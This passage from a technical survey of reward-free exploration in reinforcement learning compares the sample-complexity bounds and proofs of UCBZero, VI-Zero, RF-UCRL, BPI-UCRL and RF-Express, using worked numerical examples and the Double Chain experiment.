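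### What still holds for UCBZero

Much of the analysis survives if we return to V*. The same subtraction then gives, for every task,

0 ≤ Qₕᵏ(s,a) − Qₕ*(s,a) ≤ Q̄ₕᵏ(s,a)

where Qₕ* is the optimal action-value. Both steps are now valid, because V* is the same in every episode and does not depend on the data. If the agent averages its K estimates for the starting state, it therefore knows the best achievable value of every task to within ε after the stated number of episodes. The theorem on estimating transition probabilities needs only this, since it works with estimated values and never uses the policies. The visit guarantee rests on the pseudo-values alone, so the gap does not affect it.

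The policies are not yet guaranteed to achieve the values that the agent has estimated. A small change to the algorithm provides this guarantee, though at a higher cost. The agent also stores the lowest value that each entry of both tables has had so far, and uses these lowest values to choose actions and look up the value of the next state. Pseudo-values can then never rise. With high probability, the pseudo-value of a state is also at least the average pseudo-value of the states that follow, whichever action the agent takes. The average pseudo-value along the path of any policy therefore never exceeds the pseudo-value at the start.

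The loss of πₖ is at most the sum of the errors Qₕᵏ − Qₕ* along its path. Each of these H errors is at most the pseudo-value of its state, so the loss is at most H·V̄₁ᵏ(s₁). The original lemma would give V̄₁ᵏ(s₁) without the factor H. Because the number of episodes grows with the square of the loss bound, the modified algorithm needs about (log N + ι)·H⁷SA/ε² episodes. For H = 10, this is a hundred times the stated number, but it still grows only logarithmically with N and linearly with S.

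### VI-Zero, a model-based alternative

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, reach a logarithmic dependence on N in a different way. They study games in which two players with opposing interests act at the same time. Their theorem applies directly to an ordinary Markov decision process, which is the special case where the second player has only one action.

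Their algorithm, VI-Zero, is a zero-reward version of UCB-VI. Its bonus is

βₜ = c·(√(H²ι/t) + H²Sι/t), with ι = log(NSAHK/δ)

After K episodes, the algorithm returns the empirical model from the episode with the smallest starting pseudo-value. For each task, the agent estimates the reward function from the sampled rewards and computes the optimal policy for the returned model.

For a single agent, the number of episodes is of order

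H⁴SAι/ε² + H³S²Aι²/ε

VI-Zero's leading term is smaller than UCBZero's by a factor of H, because VI-Zero averages over all visits equally and so has smaller sampling errors.

As in the proof for UCBZero, the difficulty is that the policy computed from the empirical model depends on the data, and so does its value function. Liu and colleagues split this value function into V* and a remainder. V* is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and a union bound over the N tasks adds log N. The remainder depends on the data but is small, at most a few times the pseudo-value of the next state.

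To control the remainder, the proof bounds the error in each of the S transition probabilities separately, which produces two terms. The first is about 1/H of the average next pseudo-value, and over H steps these fractions contribute no more than a constant factor. The second is of order H²Sι/t. Because it shrinks as 1/t rather than 1/√t, its factor of S affects only the low-order term of the final bound. The loss of the final policy is at most eight times the smallest starting pseudo-value, which is never above the average.

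VI-Zero avoids the problem with the induction because it recomputes its whole table from the current model before every episode. No entry contains estimates from earlier episodes, so the proof does not need to compare policies from different times.

VI-Zero has other advantages over UCBZero. It produces a single policy for each task instead of a mixture of K policies, and the agent can use any planning method that solves the empirical model exactly. However, VI-Zero needs more memory because it has to store a model.

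The low-order term exceeds the leading term unless ε is below about H/(Sι). With S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, that threshold is about 0.014, or 0.14 per cent of the highest possible total reward. At ε = 0.1 the low-order term is almost seven times as large as the leading one. The low-order term also contains the square of ι, which makes the dependence on N somewhat stronger. In this example, going from one task to 1,000 adds about 45 per cent to the number of episodes, compared with 21 per cent for UCBZero's formula. The number of episodes still grows at most as the square of a logarithm of N.

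### One reward function, fixed but never observed

Jin and colleagues end their paper by asking whether SA·poly(H)/ε² episodes are enough when N = 1, where poly(H) is some fixed power of H. In this case, someone fixes a single reward function before exploration, but the agent sees it only afterwards. The episode count for their method has a factor of S²A instead of SA. Their lower bound also contains S²A, but it does not answer the question because its proof requires the agent to succeed on every possible reward function.

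Zhang and colleagues present their theorem as the answer, but the gap in its proof undermines it. The answer is still yes. For small ε, VI-Zero's cost is about H⁴SAι/ε², which is linear in S. For larger ε, its low-order term brings back a factor of S². The modified version of UCBZero has a bound that is linear in S for every ε, although its H⁷ factor is far from the best possible.

Jin and colleagues also left open whether their lower bound holds for a smaller number of reward functions fixed in advance. It can't hold for just a few, because an upper bound of SA·log N is below S²A when log N is well below S. Their construction uses exponentially many reward functions in S, which makes the two expressions similar in size. For S = 20, log N equals S at about 485 million reward functions. This comparison omits logarithmic factors that would shift the exact point, but treating the tasks as a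 finite list is worthwhile unless N is enormous.

### Covering all reward functions with a grid

The bound with log N is useless when N is infinite. Zhang and colleagues extend it to this case with a covering argument, which works because a good policy for one reward function is nearly as good for similar ones.

Suppose two reward functions differ by at most 1/M in every state, action and step. Then any policy's total reward differs by at most H/M between them, and so does the optimal value. A policy that is ε-optimal for one is therefore at most ε + 2H/M below the optimum for the other. With M = H/ε, this gap is at most 3ε.

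For example, suppose that in the four-state environment G gives a reward of 0.95 per step instead of 1, and B gives 0.05 instead of 0. The agent collects rewards in only two steps, so no policy's value changes by more than 0.1. The best policy for the old rewards is still the best under the new ones, where it has a value of 1.36.

A reward function consists of HSA numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing the range of each number into M equal segments divides the set of all reward functions into M^(HSA) cells, and one representative from each cell is enough. The infinite set thus becomes a finite list whose logarithm is HSA·log M. Putting N = M^(HSA) into the bound for N tasks, and choosing M = 3H/ε to bring the loss back to ε, gives a number of episodes of order

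H⁶S²A²·(log(3H/ε) + ι)/ε²

The number of reward functions no longer appears in the bound. The guarantee also covers functions chosen after inspecting the data, even though the original bound covers only functions fixed in advance. This is because the grid is fixed before exploration, and any function chosen later falls into one of its cells.

With S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, each of the 800 numbers has 300 segments, so the list contains about 10¹⁹⁸² reward functions. The logarithm of that count is only about 4,560, and the agent needs only this logarithm to compute its bonus, so it never has to go through the list. The bonus becomes almost 12 times as large as for a single task. With c = 1, the exploration bonus then stays above H for about the first 184,000 visits to each action.

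The table compares the formulas for this example in billions of episodes, with δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1. The figures for UCBZero assume that its theorem is correct.

| Reward functions | Separate runs of UCB-H | UCBZero as stated | VI-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 33 | 30 |
| 1 million | 27 million | 38 | 41 |
| All, using the grid | No finite number | 3,700 | 340,000 |

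VI-Zero does badly in the last row because the ι² in its low-order term now contains (HSA)². For very small ε its leading term dominates, and with the grid that term is of order H⁵S²A²/ε², up to logarithms. So a bound independent of N is possible even without the incomplete proof.

### Why the grid needs the full reward function

To use the grid, the agent has to identify the cell that contains the reward function. It can then replay the data with the rewards of that cell's representative and use the resulting policy. An agent given the full function can look up the cell, but one given only sampled rewards has to guess it.

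If the amount of data is fixed and the number of tasks is unlimited, some of these guesses will be badly wrong. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the data contain 20 visits to it. All 20 samples will be 0 in about one task in a million, so with several million such tasks, the agent will almost certainly judge the action worthless in at least one. Having a representative for every cell does not help, because the agent picks the wrong cell. More data makes these errors rarer, but adding enough tasks makes them likely again. The amount of data needed in the task-agnostic setting must therefore keep growing with log N. Zhang and colleagues confirm this with a lower bound.

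### Why the grid bound is loose

Zhang and colleagues note that their bound is a factor of HA weaker than the H⁵S²A/ε² of Jin and colleagues, and attribute this to the simplicity of their argument. The extra factor arises because the grid treats two reward functions as different tasks whenever any of their HSA values fall into different segments. But an agent that knows the reward function makes errors only about transitions, and these affect its estimates only through the values of the next states. For each state, action and step, there are only S such values to consider, compared with the HSA rewards that the grid tracks.

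The logarithm of the number of points in a grid over these lists would be proportional to S, which would reduce the number of exploration episodes to about H⁵S²A/ε². RF-UCRL needs no grid of reward functions because it directly bounds the error of the estimated transition probabilities.

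## How can one error bound cover every reward function?

Zhang and colleagues point out that all tasks share the same transition probabilities. An agent that will receive the full reward function can therefore bound the error its model might cause under any reward function, without listing reward functions and dividing δ among them.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, turned this idea into RF-UCRL, a reward-free algorithm related to the older optimistic algorithm UCRL. After each episode, the agent computes an upper bound on the error of its value estimates and explores where that bound is largest. It stops once the bound at the start of an episode falls to ε/2.

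### From accurate values to a good policy

Suppose the agent has finished exploring and receives a reward function r. It solves the Bellman equations for r in the empirical model, which gives it a policy π̂ that is the best one in that model. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π at the start of an episode, and V̂(π) for its value in the empirical model. If V̂(π) is within ε/2 of V(π) for every policy π, then π̂ is ε-optimal. To see why, let π* be the policy that is truly best for r, and split the loss of π̂ into three parts:

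V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher value than π̂ in the empirical model. The other two brackets are estimation errors of at most ε/2 each, so the loss is at most ε.

In the four-state environment, suppose the model's estimated probability of reaching G is 0.6 instead of 0.7 for going right at step 3, and 0.62 instead of 0.5 for going left at step 2. The estimated values are then 1.2 for going right at step 3 and 1.24 for going left at step 2. The agent goes left at step 2, which has a true value of 1, and loses the 0.4 it would have gained by going right at step 3, which has a true value of 1.4. The errors in the two value estimates are 0.24 and 0.2, and the loss is just below their sum of 0.44.

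The estimates have to be accurate for every policy because the planner picks π̂ for its high estimated value, and high estimates are often overestimates. With S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, there are about 10¹²⁰ policies that assign a fixed action to each state and step.

Jin and colleagues used the same split earlier, but allowed the planner to solve the model only approximately. The planner's error then replaces the middle bracket and adds to the loss. They also stress that only the values at the start of an episode have to be accurate, not every transition probability.

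### A bound without a reward or a policy

Fix any policy π and any reward function r. The Bellman equation for π holds in the real environment with the true probabilities P, and in the empirical model with the estimates P̂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward, which is the same in both:

Q̂ₕ(s,a) − Qₕ(s,a) = Σ [P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) − Pₕ(s′|s,a)] · Vₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) · [V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

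Here Q and V are the true values of π, the hats mark its values in the model, and both sums run over all next states s′.

The sum containing P̂ − P is the error that this step adds. Only H − h steps remain after this one, so Vₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H − h. The added error is therefore at most H − h times the total distance between the two distributions, Σ |P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) − Pₕ(s′|s,a)|. The other sum is the error from later steps, averaged over next states using the model's probabilities P̂ₕ(s′|s,a).

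RF-UCRL turns this into a table of error bounds, which the agent computes backwards from the last step. (The original version also allows later rewards to count for less, which is left out here.)

Eₕ(s,a) = the smaller of H − h and [(H − h) · √(2β(n)/n) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) · largest Eₕ₊₁(s′,b) over all actions b]

Here n is the number of visits to state s and action a at step h. The threshold β(n) grows slowly and is chosen so that √(2β(n)/n) is at least the total distance between the distributions. An unvisited pair gets the value H − h.

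With high probability, Eₕ(s,a) is an upper bound on the error |Q̂ₕ(s,a) − Qₕ(s,a)| for every policy π and every reward function. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the error is 0 because the agent knows the reward and no steps follow. If the claim holds for step h + 1, the errors carried over to step h are at most the entries Eₕ₊₁(s′,b) for the actions b that π takes. Replacing each of these with the largest entry over all actions at s′ can only raise the bound. Adding the error introduced at step h then gives the claim for step h.

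The bound does not depend on the policy because it assumes the worst action everywhere. It does not depend on the reward function because the reward cancels in the subtraction, and the rest of the proof uses only the fact that the total reward over the remaining steps lies between 0 and H − h.

### How far off can the observed frequencies be?

The threshold β(n) comes from a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution fits data from another:

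KL(P̂,P) = Σ P̂(s′) · log(P̂(s′)/P(s′))

Pinsker's inequality converts it into the total distance, which is at most √(2·KL(P̂,P)). So the agent needs n·KL(P̂,P) to stay below β(n) for every state, action and step. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if

β(n) = log(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1) · log(e(1 + n/(S − 1)))

*Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2020) proves the underlying inequality for a single distribution. The proof compares the probability of the observed draws under the true distribution P with their probability under a distribution picked uniformly at random from all possible ones. If the draws come from P, the ratio of the second probability to the first averages 1, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ′ is at most δ′.

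A randomly picked distribution makes every possible tally of n draws over S states equally likely. This lets the proof bound the ratio from below by e^(n·KL(P̂,P)) divided by the number of possible tallies. Hence, except with probability δ′,

n·KL(P̂,P) ≤ log(1/δ′) + log(number of possible tallies)

A tally has S − 1 free entries because the last one follows from the total. Four states and 100 draws give 176,851 possible tallies, and the logarithm of that number is 12.1. The simpler expression (S − 1)·log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))) gives 13.6. Setting δ′ to δ/(2SAH) and applying the union bound to the SAH distributions gives the first term of β(n). The inequality also holds for all values of n at once, which matters because the agent checks its data after every episode to decide whether to stop.

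For S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, β(1,000) is about 105. Only about 10 of this comes from log(2SAH/δ), and the rest from the free entries.

### Is the factor of S real?

A direct calculation shows that errors of this size do occur, so the S − 1 is not just the result of a loose inequality. The action in the earlier example leads to each of a thousand states with equal probability. Suppose the agent tries it 100,000 times. For a reward function fixed in advance that gives a reward of 1 in half of the states, the estimated chance of a reward is typically off by 0.0013. For a function chosen after the trials that gives a reward of 1 in exactly the states that came up more often than expected, the estimate is about 0.04 too high.

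The larger of these two errors is √999, or about 32, times the smaller. The 999 is the number of free parameters in the distribution. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, so the agent needs 999 times as many visits to bring the larger error down to the smaller one.

RF-UCRL's bound is valid here but loose. With A = 4, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, √(2β(n)/n) is 0.34, more than eight times the error that the worst reward function typically causes. Part of the gap comes from the logarithm of n in β(n).

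### Exploring where the error may be largest

Before each episode, the agent recomputes the table from all its data. In every state it then takes the action with the largest Eₕ(s,a). Since Eₕ includes the bounds of later steps, the agent will cross well-known states to reach poorly known ones. It stops once E₁ at the starting state is at most ε/2 for every action. The model then meets the condition of the planning step for all reward functions, and the agent returns its data.

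RF-UCRL's table is a set of pseudo-values much like those of VI-Zero, and both algorithms explore by backward planning with a reward of zero. VI-Zero needs to handle only N fixed tasks, and S appears in a part of its bonus that shrinks as 1/n. RF-UCRL's bonus has S under the square root and shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n.

Unlike UCBZero, RF-UCRL has a rule for when to stop, so it can finish early in an easy environment. But it stops only once its error bound is small, even if the actual errors became small much earlier. In the four-state environment with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, E₁ must fall to 0.25 before RF-UCRL can stop. If visits were spread evenly, this would take about 327,000 visits to every action in every state that the agent can reach at a given step.

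### How many episodes RF-UCRL needs

To bound the number of episodes, Kaufmann and colleagues add up the bonuses, much as in the analysis of UCB-VI. The table Eₕ averages over the model's transitions, whereas the agent moves according to the true ones. Switching from P̂ to P costs another error term of the same size as the bonus. Following the agent's policy from the first step to the last then gives, for every episode before the agent stops,

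ε/2 ≤ 3 · Σ (H − h) · √(β(n)/n), summed over the steps and averaged over the paths that the policy may take

with each root capped at 1. The counts n are random, and the proof replaces them by the expected number of visits. The remaining δ/2 of the failure probability covers this replacement, since some counts may fall far below their expectation.

Over T episodes, the visits at any one step are spread over at most SA pairs, so the terms 1/√n add up to at most (1 + √2)·√(SAT). There are H steps, and each has a factor of at most H. Adding the inequalities for all T episodes therefore gives

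T·ε ≤ 12(1 + √2) · H² · √(SAT·β(T))

The left side grows in proportion to T and the right side only slightly faster than √T, so the inequality must fail eventually, and the agent must have stopped by then. Solving for T gives

T ≤ 839 · H⁴SA·β(T)/ε²

β(T) is the sum of log(2SAH/δ) and S − 1 times a logarithm, so the number of episodes is of order (SAH⁴/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S), apart from further logarithms. When δ is fixed and ε is small, this is of order H⁴S²A/ε². Because log(1/δ) is added to S rather than multiplied by it, lowering δ increases the number of episodes only slightly when S is large. In the example with S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, lowering δ from 5 per cent to one in a million adds about 2.5 per cent to the number of episodes (with the constant set to 1).

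If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its visits from all H steps into one estimate per state and action, which reduces the H⁴ factor to H³. For transitions that may change with the step, Ridel and Cohen proved in 2026 that every method needs at least order H³S²A/ε² episodes. RF-UCRL is a factor of H above this lower bound.

Jin and colleagues' bound was H⁵S²A/ε² plus a low-order term of H⁷S⁴A/ε. Ignoring logarithms, the second term is larger unless ε is below 1/(H²S²), which is 1/40,000 in the example. RF-UCRL's bound has no such term, so the improvement for realistic ε is much greater than the factor of H between the leading terms.

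### Tracking S numbers instead of HSA

The grid that extended UCBZero to all rewards had HSA coordinates, whereas RF-UCRL in effect has to track only the values of the S possible next states. A grid over lists of these values would also work, and Jin and colleagues use one in their proof. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to H = 10 into 10,000 segments for each of 20 next states. Rounding values to this grid adds at most 0.01 to the error over a whole episode. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about 184, compared with 4,560 for the grid over rewards. The guarantee must hold for each of the HSA combinations of state, action and step, but the union bound adds only log(HSA) for this, or 6.7 in the example.

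A bound on the total distance Σ |P̂ − P| makes even this grid unnecessary, because it limits the error for the worst possible list of next-state values and therefore for every list.

With the constant set to 1, RF-UCRL's formula gives about 35 billion episodes for all reward functions in the example. UCBZero with its grid needs 3.7 trillion on the same terms, and UCB-H needs 27 billion for a single reward function. The constant in the actual proof is 839, which raises RF-UCRL's figure to about 38 trillion. These numbers are useful for comparing methods but are of little use for predicting how long a real run would take.

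### Rewards chosen after seeing the data

The only random event in RF-UCRL's guarantee is whether the observed frequencies are close enough to the true probabilities. That condition doesn't involve the reward function, so if it is met, the error bound holds for every reward function, including one designed after studying the data for weaknesses.

The same reasoning covers a long series of reward functions, each chosen in light of earlier results, as when an engineer keeps adjusting the reward. Jin and colleagues state their guarantee for this adaptive case too. The probability of failure stays at δ for the whole series because all the plans rely on the same event.

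Like the grid over rewards, this argument requires knowing the full reward function, because sampled rewards would not cancel when one Bellman equation is subtracted from the other.

### An algorithm from 1994

RF-UCRL closely resembles an algorithm from 26 years earlier. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Fiechter (1994) studied an agent that always starts in the same state and can reset to it. The agent must find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In an episodic environment every new episode is a reset, although later researchers saw the reliance on resets as a limitation.

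Fiechter's algorithm was designed to find a good policy for one reward function, but it explores without using the reward. It computes upper bounds on the error in its value estimate for any policy under any reward function, and acts greedily with respect to those bounds. Kaufmann and colleagues recognized that the algorithm also solves the reward-free problem.

Fiechter also rounded the error bounds down to whole multiples of a small number. The original analysis relies on this rounding to show that at least one rounded value must fall after a certain number of steps. It gives a bound of order S²A/((1 − γ)⁷ε³), where γ is the factor by which rewards lose weight with each step. Since 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H, this corresponds to H⁷S²A/ε³. Adding up the bonuses makes the rounding unnecessary and reduces the bound by a factor of H³/ε.

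Kaufmann and colleagues also correct the size of the error term. Fiechter's version uses log(2SAH/δ) in place of β(n), which leaves out a term that grows with S. Kaufmann and colleagues believe this makes the error term too small to guarantee a valid upper bound, and they trace the problem to missing union bounds.

The thousand-state example supports them, at least for reward functions chosen after exploration. If Fiechter's term shrinks with the number of visits as RF-UCRL's does, it is 0.017 after 100,000 visits (again with A = 4, H = 10 and δ = 0.05). The reward function that picks out the overrepresented states causes a larger error, about 0.04.

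### BPI-UCRL, for a single reward function

An agent with only one reward function can use RF-UCRL, but it would spend time exploring regions that don't matter for that function. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm for best-policy identification (BPI), the task of finding a near-optimal policy for a single reward function. This algorithm, BPI-UCRL, observes the rewards while it explores.

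BPI-UCRL considers all transition probabilities compatible with the data, meaning their KL divergence from the observed frequencies is at most β(n)/n. From these it computes an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value of each action. The agent explores by taking the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the two bounds on the starting state's value are at most ε apart, and returns the policy that takes, in each state, the action with the highest lower bound. That policy has a value of at least the lower bound, so it is at most ε below the optimum.

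This stopping rule fixes a weakness of single-reward methods such as UCB-VI, which return one of their K policies at random. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, 2020) calculate that this random choice makes the required number of episodes grow with 1/δ², a factor of 400 for δ = 0.05, whereas in BPI-UCRL δ appears only inside a logarithm.

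The bound that Kaufmann and colleagues prove for BPI-UCRL is nevertheless the same as RF-UCRL's, except that the constant has a factor of 64 instead of 144. The bound still contains the extra S because BPI-UCRL uses the same threshold β(n).

This factor of S can be avoided for a single reward function. A later algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, BPI-UCBVI, achieves H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε², up to logarithms. The main part of its bonus concerns only the fixed optimal values and uses a threshold without the factor S. The larger threshold remains in a part that shrinks as 1/n. Their theorem covers only ε up to 1/S², which is 0.0025 for S = 20. No such change can remove the S for all reward functions at once, because the lower bound of Jin and colleagues contains S².

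### Exploring a chain of 31 states

Kaufmann and colleagues tested both algorithms in a simulated environment called Double Chain. It has 31 states in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. At each of H = 20 steps it tries to move left or right, and with probability 0.1 it moves the other way. The only reward, 1 per step, is in the rightmost state.

The experimenters compared RF-UCRL and BPI-UCRL with an agent that acts at random and with one that has a generative model. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample transition for any state and action, so this agent can sample all state-action pairs equally often without having to reach them first. Only BPI-UCRL was given the rewards during exploration. The experimenters set δ = 0.1 in the thresholds and averaged the results over 48 runs. For RF-UCRL, they removed the cap of H − h on the error bounds. The bounds remain valid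 without the cap, and the algorithm performed better.

The agents were compared by the error in their estimates of the optimal value at the starting state, as a function of the number of transitions collected. This error fell fastest for BPI-UCRL, as expected, because it has access to the reward. RF-UCRL's error was close to that of the agent with the generative model, although RF-UCRL had to reach each state before sampling it.

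The random agent failed to reach the ends of the chain. Moving at random reaches a given end in only about one episode in 2,500, whereas always heading for that end succeeds in about 71 per cent of episodes. RF-UCRL targeted rarely visited states and covered the whole chain. BPI-UCRL concentrated on the right-hand side, so its data would probably be a poor basis for planning if the reward moved to the left end. Moving the reward would have tested RF-UCRL's main advantage directly, but the experiment did not include this.

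Another test recorded when each algorithm's stopping rule took effect for different values of ε. RF-UCRL ran for up to 100 million transitions (5 million episodes) and BPI-UCRL for up to one million (50,000 episodes). BPI-UCRL stopped much earlier. The proven bounds differ only by a constant factor of 2.25, so they do not account for this difference. Kaufmann and colleagues left open whether a better analysis of BPI-UCRL could explain it.

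The agents behaved the same way in a second environment, a grid of 21 × 21 states with four directions of movement and a reward in a single state. Neither comparison included the method of Jin and colleagues, because its guarantee specifies the required numbers of episodes only up to unknown constants, so there was no definite version to run.

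## How does a bonus of 1/n save a factor of the horizon?

RF-UCRL's bonus, like the simplest bonus of UCB-VI, allows for a next-step value that varies over its full range at every step, and this costs a factor of H. Ménard and colleagues save this factor in RF-Express, a reward-free algorithm that needs of order

(SAH³/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

episodes, apart from further logarithms. Ridel and Cohen later proved that no method can save another factor of H.

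### The variance obstacle

With a single known reward, a variance-based bonus saves the factor of H because the variances of the next-step values add up to at most H² over an episode. An agent without rewards cannot compute these variances.

RF-Express uses the variance only in the proof, not in the algorithm. For any reward function, the total variance over the steps of an episode is at most H². The proof calculates the largest error that any split of this variance across the steps could cause, and the result depends only on visit counts.

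Suppose H = 10 and the agent has visited everywhere equally often. The budget for the total variance is 100, and the worst case is a variance of 10 at each step. The standard deviation is then 3.16 per step, which adds up to 31.6 over the episode. If the variance could be 100 at every step, the standard deviations would add up to 100, which is larger by a factor of √10. Because the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the error, the budget saves a factor of H = 10.

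### A Bernstein inequality for all value functions

Bernstein's inequality limits the error of an average in terms of its variance, but the standard version applies to one value function fixed in advance. Ménard and colleagues derive a version that covers all value functions at once. They start from the same condition as RF-UCRL, that KL(P̂,P) is at most β(n)/n for every state, action and step, with a slightly larger threshold:

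β(n) = log(3SAH/δ) + S · log(8e(n + 1))

When this condition holds, every function f of the next state with values between 0 and H satisfies

|Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] · f(s′)| ≤ √(2 · Var(f) · β(n)/n) + (2/3) · H · β(n)/n

where Var(f) is the variance of f under the true probabilities P.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function g, KL(P̂,P) is at least the average of g under P̂ minus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. If f lies between 0 and 1 and g is λ times the amount by which f falls short of its true average, then the average of g under P̂ is λ times the estimation error, and the logarithm is at most about λ²·Var(f)/2 for small λ. The error is therefore at most about β(n)/(nλ) + λ·Var(f)/2. The best λ makes this bound √(2·Var(f)·β(n)/n), and the last term of the inequality covers larger values of λ.

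The gain is greatest when the variance is small. Suppose that H = 10, β(n)/n = 0.01, and the next-step value is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The total-distance bound used in RF-UCRL allows an error of 1.41, and the new inequality allows 0.21.

### Switching to the model's variances

As in RF-UCRL, the error at one step is at most the error added there plus the average of the next step's error under the model's probabilities P̂. Adding up the variances along an episode therefore requires the variances of the model's values V̂ under P̂, but the inequality above contains the variances of the true values V under P.

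Replacing P by P̂ at most doubles the variance and adds 4H²β(n)/n. Replacing V by V̂ at most doubles it again and adds 2H times the average gap between the two value functions at the next state. This gap is the next step's error, but it now stands under a square root, multiplied by 8H·β(n)/n. Since √(xy) is at most x + y, the proof can split this root into 1/H of the gap and a separate term, 8H²β(n)/n. The result is

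error at step h ≤ 3 · √(model variance · β(n)/n) + 15H² · β(n)/n + (1 + 1/H) · next step's average error

The factors of 1 + 1/H multiply to less than e over an episode. The constant 15 is large enough to allow for capping H²β(n)/n at 1 under the square root.

### A Bellman equation for variances

For a fixed policy π, let σ²ₕ(s,a) be the variance of the total reward from step h onwards. It satisfies an equation with the same form as the Bellman equation, in which a variance takes the place of the reward:

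σ²ₕ(s,a) = variance of Vₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) · σ²ₕ₊₁(s′,π(s′))

The deviation at each step has mean zero given everything that happened before, so the cross terms vanish and the variances add. Applying the equation at every step from first to last shows that the variances along the policy's path sum, on average, to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H².

One policy in the four-state environment waits once, moves on at step 2 and goes right at step 3. Its only uncertain transition is the one out of C, where the next-step value is 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. That value has variance 0.84, which is also the variance of the total reward because the other steps add nothing. RF-UCRL's bonus still allows for the full range at all but the last of them.

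The equation holds in any Markov decision process, including the empirical model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance part of the error over a whole episode is at most a constant times

√(sum of the variances) · √(sum of β(n)/n) ≤ √(sum of H²β(n)/n)

where the sums are averages over the policy's path in the model. The variances have gone, and only visit counts remain. The other part of the error, 15H²β(n)/n, already has this form, so a single table can bound both.

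### The algorithm and its stopping rule

RF-Express computes the following table backwards from the last step:

Wₕ(s,a) = the smaller of H and [15H² · β(n)/n + (1 + 1/H) · Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) · largest Wₕ₊₁(s′,b) over all actions b]

Unvisited pairs get the value H, and all entries after the last step are 0. In every state the agent takes the action with the largest entry. Let W₁ be the largest entry for the starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's estimate of a policy's value at the start of an episode is off by at most

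3e · √W₁ + W₁

for every policy, every reward function and every episode. The agent stops when this expression falls to ε/2 and returns the empirical model. The planning argument is the same as for RF-UCRL. For ε = 0.1, W₁ has to fall below about 0.00004.

RF-UCRL's table contains an error bound for every state and step. Each entry of W instead adds up squared errors, so it gives an error bound only after taking a square root. Ménard and colleagues take the root at the end, and only for the initial state, because the planner needs accurate values only there. Taking it at each step and then adding would bring back the extra factor of H. The same derivation would give a bound from any later state, but the algorithm doesn't need one.

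The squared scale also explains why the bonus shrinks as 1/n. The error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n, as does the KL divergence between P̂ and P. For any policy, the KL divergence between the model's distribution over whole episodes and the true one is the sum of the divergences at each step, weighted by how often the policy reaches each state in the model. Apart from the cap, W₁/H² bounds this sum from above for every policy. RF-Express therefore follows the policy for which the model's predictions of whole episodes could be furthest from the truth.

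### How many episodes RF-Express needs

In every episode before the agent stops, 3e√W₁ + W₁ is larger than ε/2. Ménard and colleagues add this inequality up over T episodes. For each combination of state, action and step, the terms 1/n add up to about log T. There are SAH such combinations, and each bonus contains H², so the values of W₁ add up to at most

336e³ · H³SA · log(T + 1) · β(T)

The values of √W₁ then add up to at most the square root of T times this sum. Tε is therefore at most of order √(T · H³SA · log T · β(T)) plus a smaller term, and solving for T gives the H³ rate. (The preprint's proof has ε instead of ε/2 at this point, which makes its constant too small but does not change the rate.)

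The theorem holds for every ε up to 1, and its bound, unlike that of Jin and colleagues, has no low-order term with a higher power of S. In the conference version, Ménard and colleagues point out that the part with log(1/δ) matches the single-reward lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, so lowering δ requires no more data than necessary.

### The two bonuses compared

The table shows both bonuses for H = 10, with β(n) set to 1 so their values depend only on the horizon factors and the visit counts. Kaufmann and colleagues use H − h in place of H, which makes RF-UCRL's bonus slightly smaller.

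| Visits n | RF-UCRL: H·√(2β/n) | RF-Express: 15H²β/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 150 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

RF-Express has the larger bonus in every row, but its bonus falls by a factor of 10 from one row to the next, compared with 3.2 for RF-UCRL. Ménard and colleagues call RF-Express more exploratory because its bonus drops more sharply after a visit, so the agent tends to try other actions before it returns.

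This only works once the entries are below the cap of H = 10. With the actual thresholds for S = 20, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bonus after 1,000 visits is 4.6 for RF-UCRL and 316 for RF-Express. RF-UCRL's bonus falls below its cap after about 140 visits to an action, while RF-Express's takes about 43,000. Until then, RF-Express gives that action the same entry as an untried one.

The constants also delay stopping. In the four-state environment with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, if visits were evenly spread, RF-Express would need about 530 million visits to each action in each state at each step before stopping, compared with 327,000 for RF-UCRL. If the two thresholds β(n) were equal and ε were small, RF-Express would stop earlier than RF-UCRL only when episodes had more than about 3,400 steps. A more careful proof could lower this number, since the factors 3e and 15 come from rounding up. As specified,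 RF-Express's better rate does not make it preferable for short episodes.

### Stationary transitions and a total reward of 1

Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, reach a bound that contains H only inside logarithms:

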